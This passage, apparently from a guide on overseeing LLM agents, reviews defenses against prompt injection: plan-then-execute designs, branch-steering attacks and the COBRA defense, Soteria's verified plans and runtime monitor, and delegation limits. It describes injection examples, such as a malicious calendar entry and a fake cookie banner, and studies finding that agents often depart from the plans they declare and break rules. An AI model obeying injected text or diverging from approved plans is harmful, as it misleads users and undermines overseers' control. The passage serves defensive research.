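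One defense against prompt injection is the plan-then-execute pattern. The agent writes a list of tool calls using only the user's request, before it reads anything from outside, and can then make only those calls. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans two calls, one to read today's calendar and one to email the boss at a known address. A malicious calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient. The guide *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes a version that also checks the plan against fixed security policies before anything runs.

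The pattern protects the choice and order of the agent's actions, a property that security researchers call control flow integrity. It doesn't protect the content that passes through those actions, so the malicious calendar entry could still rewrite the body of the email. If a plan allows an assistant to search for files and move them without specifying which ones, an injection could get it to move sensitive files to a public drive. The pattern also doesn't help if the user has unknowingly pasted the attacker's text into the request.

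How much flexibility the agent loses depends on the job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email and calendar assistant would lose little, because a stranger's message should rarely determine what the assistant does next. An agent that answers questions from a database loses more, because it can no longer try another query when a result doesn't answer the question.

The loss is greatest for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, because where they should click depends on what is there. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a planner that never sees the screen writes a whole program in advance, with branches for what might appear. As the program runs, a separate model looks at the screen and answers the planner's prewritten questions, such as whether a cookie banner is visible. The answers determine which of the existing branches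 run but can't create new ones.

On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, this design kept at most 57% of the performance of the leading models, though it improved some smaller models by up to 19%. The plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for an earlier system that used tools such as "send email". In any one run, about half of the steps were fallbacks that the agent never used. A plan complete enough to protect the agent can therefore be too long for an overseer to read and approve.

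An attacker can also try to influence which branch the agent takes, which Foerster and colleagues call "branch steering". In their example, an advertisement imitates a cookie banner, and the agent clicks it because its plan includes dismissing cookie banners. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents a system called COBRA as a defense. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, COBRA gives each branch a list of permitted destinations and tools, and it blocks requests outside that list. Because a planner that can't see the screen may miss a possible state, COBRA also combines several candidate plans. Using five gives a good balance between usefulness and computation.

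### Whether agents follow the plans they announce

Approving a plan means little if the agent then does something else. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested three language models on four benchmarks: household tasks in ALFWorld, web tasks in Mind2Web and WebArena, and software repairs in SWE-bench Verified. Each model worked under three conditions. In the first, it had no explicit plan. In the second, it wrote a plan, which then went as text to an ordinary ReAct loop. In the third, it chose one of four planning modes, and a program built for that mode controlled the work:

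- **Predefined:** the agent follows a fixed plan without revising it.
- **Sequential:** the agent revises the rest of the plan as it sees results.
- **Hierarchical:** an orchestrator divides the task into subgoals for workers.
- **Search:** the agent carries out up to four plans, each from a fresh start, and a model acting as judge picks the most promising run.

For the second condition, Oota and colleagues wrote a program to check whether the agent had kept to its plan. It allowed extra actions, but every step it could check had to appear in the declared order. They summarise the result as 22% to 45% of runs on three benchmarks. That range fits eight of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, but leaves out the lowest: Gemma 4 kept its plan in only 12.1% of the software repairs. The fourth benchmark, WebArena, had higher rates. The table gives the range across the three models:

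| Benchmark | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% |
| Mind2Web | 28–45% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% |
| WebArena | 42–68% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% |

Agents complete longer plans as written less often partly because each step is another chance to depart from the plan. An agent that keeps each step 85% of the time will keep a whole five-step plan 44% of the time and a whole nine-step plan 23% of the time. In ALFWorld the fall was much steeper. Oota and colleagues attribute WebArena's better results to short plans, but in their table its plans averaged five to seven steps, about as many as elsewhere, so something else must also have helped.

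Leaving a plan isn't always a mistake, and the checking program doesn't assess whether a departure was sensible. People also find it hard to say whether an agent kept to its plan. Two annotators who read the same 100 ALFWorld runs agreed on 71, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.35 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The program's agreement with each annotator was about as low, at 0.31 and 0.34. An overseer who compares the finished work with the plan should therefore expect many arguable cases.

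Putting a program in charge of the plan often raised success, but by very different amounts. These are the results for DeepSeek-V4:

| Benchmark | Plan given as text | Fixed plan enforced | Best enforced mode | Mode chosen by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.92 (search) | 0.72 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.44 (hierarchical) | 0.42 |
| WebArena | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.58 (search) | 0.46 |

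The rise from 0.48 to 0.92 came from search. More attempts explain only a small part of it, because three runs without a plan, with the same judge choosing among them, reached 0.53. But search needs a world the agent can reset, and the workshop agent can't buy tickets under four plans and keep the best outcome. A single fixed plan is the easiest to approve, but enforcing one helped somewhat in ALFWorld, made almost no difference to the software repairs and hurt performance in WebArena.

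Oota and colleagues identified the best modes in the table by trying all four on every task. The models didn't reliably pick those modes. When the researchers shuffled a model's choices among the tasks, the expected success rate stayed about the same, so the models showed no clear sign of matching the mode to the task. Showing models example tasks with suitable modes raised DeepSeek-V4's success in ALFWorld by up to 16 percentage points, but helped much less on the other benchmarks.

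Success was also hard to predict from the plan. Another language model scored the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3 without seeing what happened next, and the correlation between score and success never exceeded 0.18. Most average scores were high, which may have limited the correlation. An overseer can still reject a plan that includes something forbidden, but may not be able to tell whether one that looks acceptable will work.

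### Checking the plan first and each action later

A program can check a plan more strictly if someone has written the rules in a form it can test. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system and tests it on customer service for an airline and a shop, and on longer office and computer tasks. A language model first translates the written policies into logical rules, which people then check and complete. This took a few hours for each area and produced 24 to 41 rules.

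Suppose a customer wants to cancel a flight. The airline's rules include that the booking must be less than a day old and that the customer must not have flown any part of it. Soteria then works as follows:

1. A planner writes a plan as a set of states, with a condition on each move between them. For standard procedures such as cancellations and refunds, it can use sub-plans that Soteria has already verified. Each sub-plan has a contract stating what it needs and what it guarantees, so the planner doesn't have to work out its inner steps again.
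2. A theorem prover checks that every call meets the tool's requirements, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every route through it obeys the rules. If the plan cancels the booking without checking for flown flights, the prover rejects it and the planner gets up to eight tries to repair it.
3. During the work, a monitor checks each call just before it happens and blocks any that would break a rule. The agent can then look at the plan to find another way forward.

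If the prover never accepts a plan, Soteria uses the best partly verified one and relies on the monitor. Soteria can run in strict mode, where the agent can take only the actions that the plan allows at that point, or in guided mode, where the agent can depart from the plan as long as it breaks no rule. For example, if a customer cancelling one booking also asks about another, the agent can look up the second booking in guided mode but not in strict mode.

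He and colleagues compared Soteria with an unguarded agent and three other safeguards on 207 tasks, using four models. They counted a task as a success only if the agent finished it without breaking a rule. Soteria had the highest success rate for every model in every area, on average 1.7 times that of the best alternative. With Claude Opus 4.6, it succeeded in 88% of the airline tasks, compared with 56% for the best alternative. Soteria never broke a rule, while the alternatives followed the rules in at most 93% of the tasks in any group. This is largely by design, because the monitor enforces the same rules that define a violation. If the people checking the translation had missed a rule, the monitor wouldn't have enforced it.

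A further test on the airline tasks added one part of the system at a time. Each cell gives the success rate, followed by the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule:

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Single plan, unverified | 44%; 74% | 32%; 54% |
| With verification | 46%; 80% | 32%; 56% |
| With verified sub-plans as well | 50%; 80% | 38%; 58% |
| With the monitor as well | 60%; 100% | 62%; 100% |

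Verifying the plan in advance reduced rule-breaking only modestly, because the agent could still depart from the plan and some plans never passed every check. Most of the improvement came from the monitor, which checks commitments at the last possible moment. Sub-plans mainly made verification easier. With them, 65 of 68 plans passed within eight tries, compared with 38 of 60 without.

Checking the plan can still catch a violation that the monitor would notice too late. One rule in the office tasks requires an agent to read back any file it writes. A guard that looks only at the current call can't tell whether the agent will do this, but the prover can check that every route to a successful finish includes that step. *Contract-first decomposition* instead relies on checking each finished piece.

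The office-task results suggest that safety and usefulness sometimes conflict, although He et al. conclude that they need not. Without safeguards, Opus 4.6 finished 30% of these tasks but broke rules in more than half of the ones it finished. With Soteria, it finished 19%, which is a better result if following the rules matters, but it left more tasks undone. Soteria also cost more than twice as much per task as unguarded Opus in the airline conversations, because it made a new plan at each turn, but less than half as much in the office tasks, where it needed only one plan.

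### Narrowing authority at each handover

An overseer can also approve limits early and leave the choices within them for later. This is useful when delegates have delegates of their own, because the person at the top can't approve a plan that someone three levels down hasn't made yet. The limits can cover what a delegate may touch (its scope), how many more times the work may change hands (its depth) and when the authority ends (its expiry). If Sₖ, dₖ and tₖ are these limits after handover k, a simple rule for passing authority on is

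Sₖ₊₁ ⊆ Sₖ, dₖ₊₁ ≤ dₖ − 1, tₖ₊₁ ≤ tₖ.

For the workshop, the result might be:

| Who receives authority | Scope | Further handovers | Ends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop agent | All the event's files and bookings | 2 | 30 April |
| Hall delegate | Venue files and bookings | 1 | 10 April |
| Local agent | Reading the venue files | 0 | 3 April |

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) shows how to enforce limits like these on top of an organisation's existing permissions. The system stores each delegation as a link in a graph and checks the graph whenever an agent tries to use a resource. It allows access only if the agent has an active session covering that resource and an unbroken chain of valid delegations leads back to a person who has the same access. The paper proves that, under some conditions on how the permissions are set up, no agent can get access without such a chain.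 The hall delegate's link can expire, or the head of department can remove it, without either agent's agreement. The local agent then loses its access too, unless it has another valid chain.

In the main example, Alice delegates a coding job to a planning agent, which lets one agent read documents and another change code. A document contains a hidden instruction to release the code. The reading agent may believe it, but has no authority to act on it. The planning agent could still believe the reading agent's report and ask the coding agent to release the code, which the coding agent may well have the authority to do. Narrow scopes therefore limit what each delegate can do, but they don't ensure that the delegates use their combined authority well.

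Ibrahim and Li leave each organisation to define what counts as a narrower scope, and they describe the depth limit as an optional addition to the basic model. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds in artificial copies of a document store and a workplace chat system, with up to about 786,000 stored relations. Some checks took much longer, and in the largest tests the average check took about 2.2 times as long as it did without delegation. The system protects only what agents reach through its checkpoints.

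### Approving what is costly to reverse

These results suggest that the overseer should approve commitments that are hard or expensive to reverse, shortly before the agent makes them, and leave the rest to automatic checks and limits on authority. For example, if the workshop agent can cancel the hall for free until 1 May, it can book without asking, then ask the head of department on 30 April whether to keep the booking, when the speaker will probably have replied.

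There is a fairly strong case for waiting until just before an action to ask for approval. Oota and colleagues' agents usually left their plans, so an overseer who approved a plan would often have approved things the agents didn't do. Soteria's agents kept breaking rules after verification, until a monitor checked the actual calls. Asking people to approve every action isn't a good alternative, because Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe ones. Suppose agents make 100 requests in a day, two of which would do lasting harm. If a reviewer sees all 100 and catches 60% of the harmful ones, 0.8 get through on average. If the reviewer sees only the ten that are hard to reverse, including both harmful ones, and catches 95% of the harmful ones, 0.1 get through on average.

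This depends on correctly sorting requests by how easily they can be reversed. If one of the two harmful requests looks easy to reverse and never reaches the reviewer, an average of 1.05 harmful requests get through, which is worse than checking everything. Sorting is fairly easy when a tool has a name like "cancel reservation". It is much harder when the action is a click, because the same click can log in to an account or delete data depending on what is under the pointer, as Foerster and colleagues point out. Sending a hall the list of participants takes a second, but the disclosure can't be undone.

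The sorting also has to allow for costs that are small separately but large together, like the fees for changing the workshop's date. More generally, subtasks that each look harmless can be harmful together, so the overseer has reason to read the outline of the plan early, even if its details will change.

Sometimes the overseer should review related steps together, before the agent takes the first costly one. He et al. note that blocking an action late can leave an agent stuck because of what it has already done. If a head of department approves a non-refundable hall in March and refuses the speaker's airfare in April, she has paid for a hall with no speaker. She should consider both expenses before the agent pays for either, even though the fare is still only an estimate. None of these studies compared reviewers who approved only the costly commitments with reviewers who approved everything,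 so they don't show how often misjudging which commitments are costly would cancel out the benefit of reviewing those commitments more closely.
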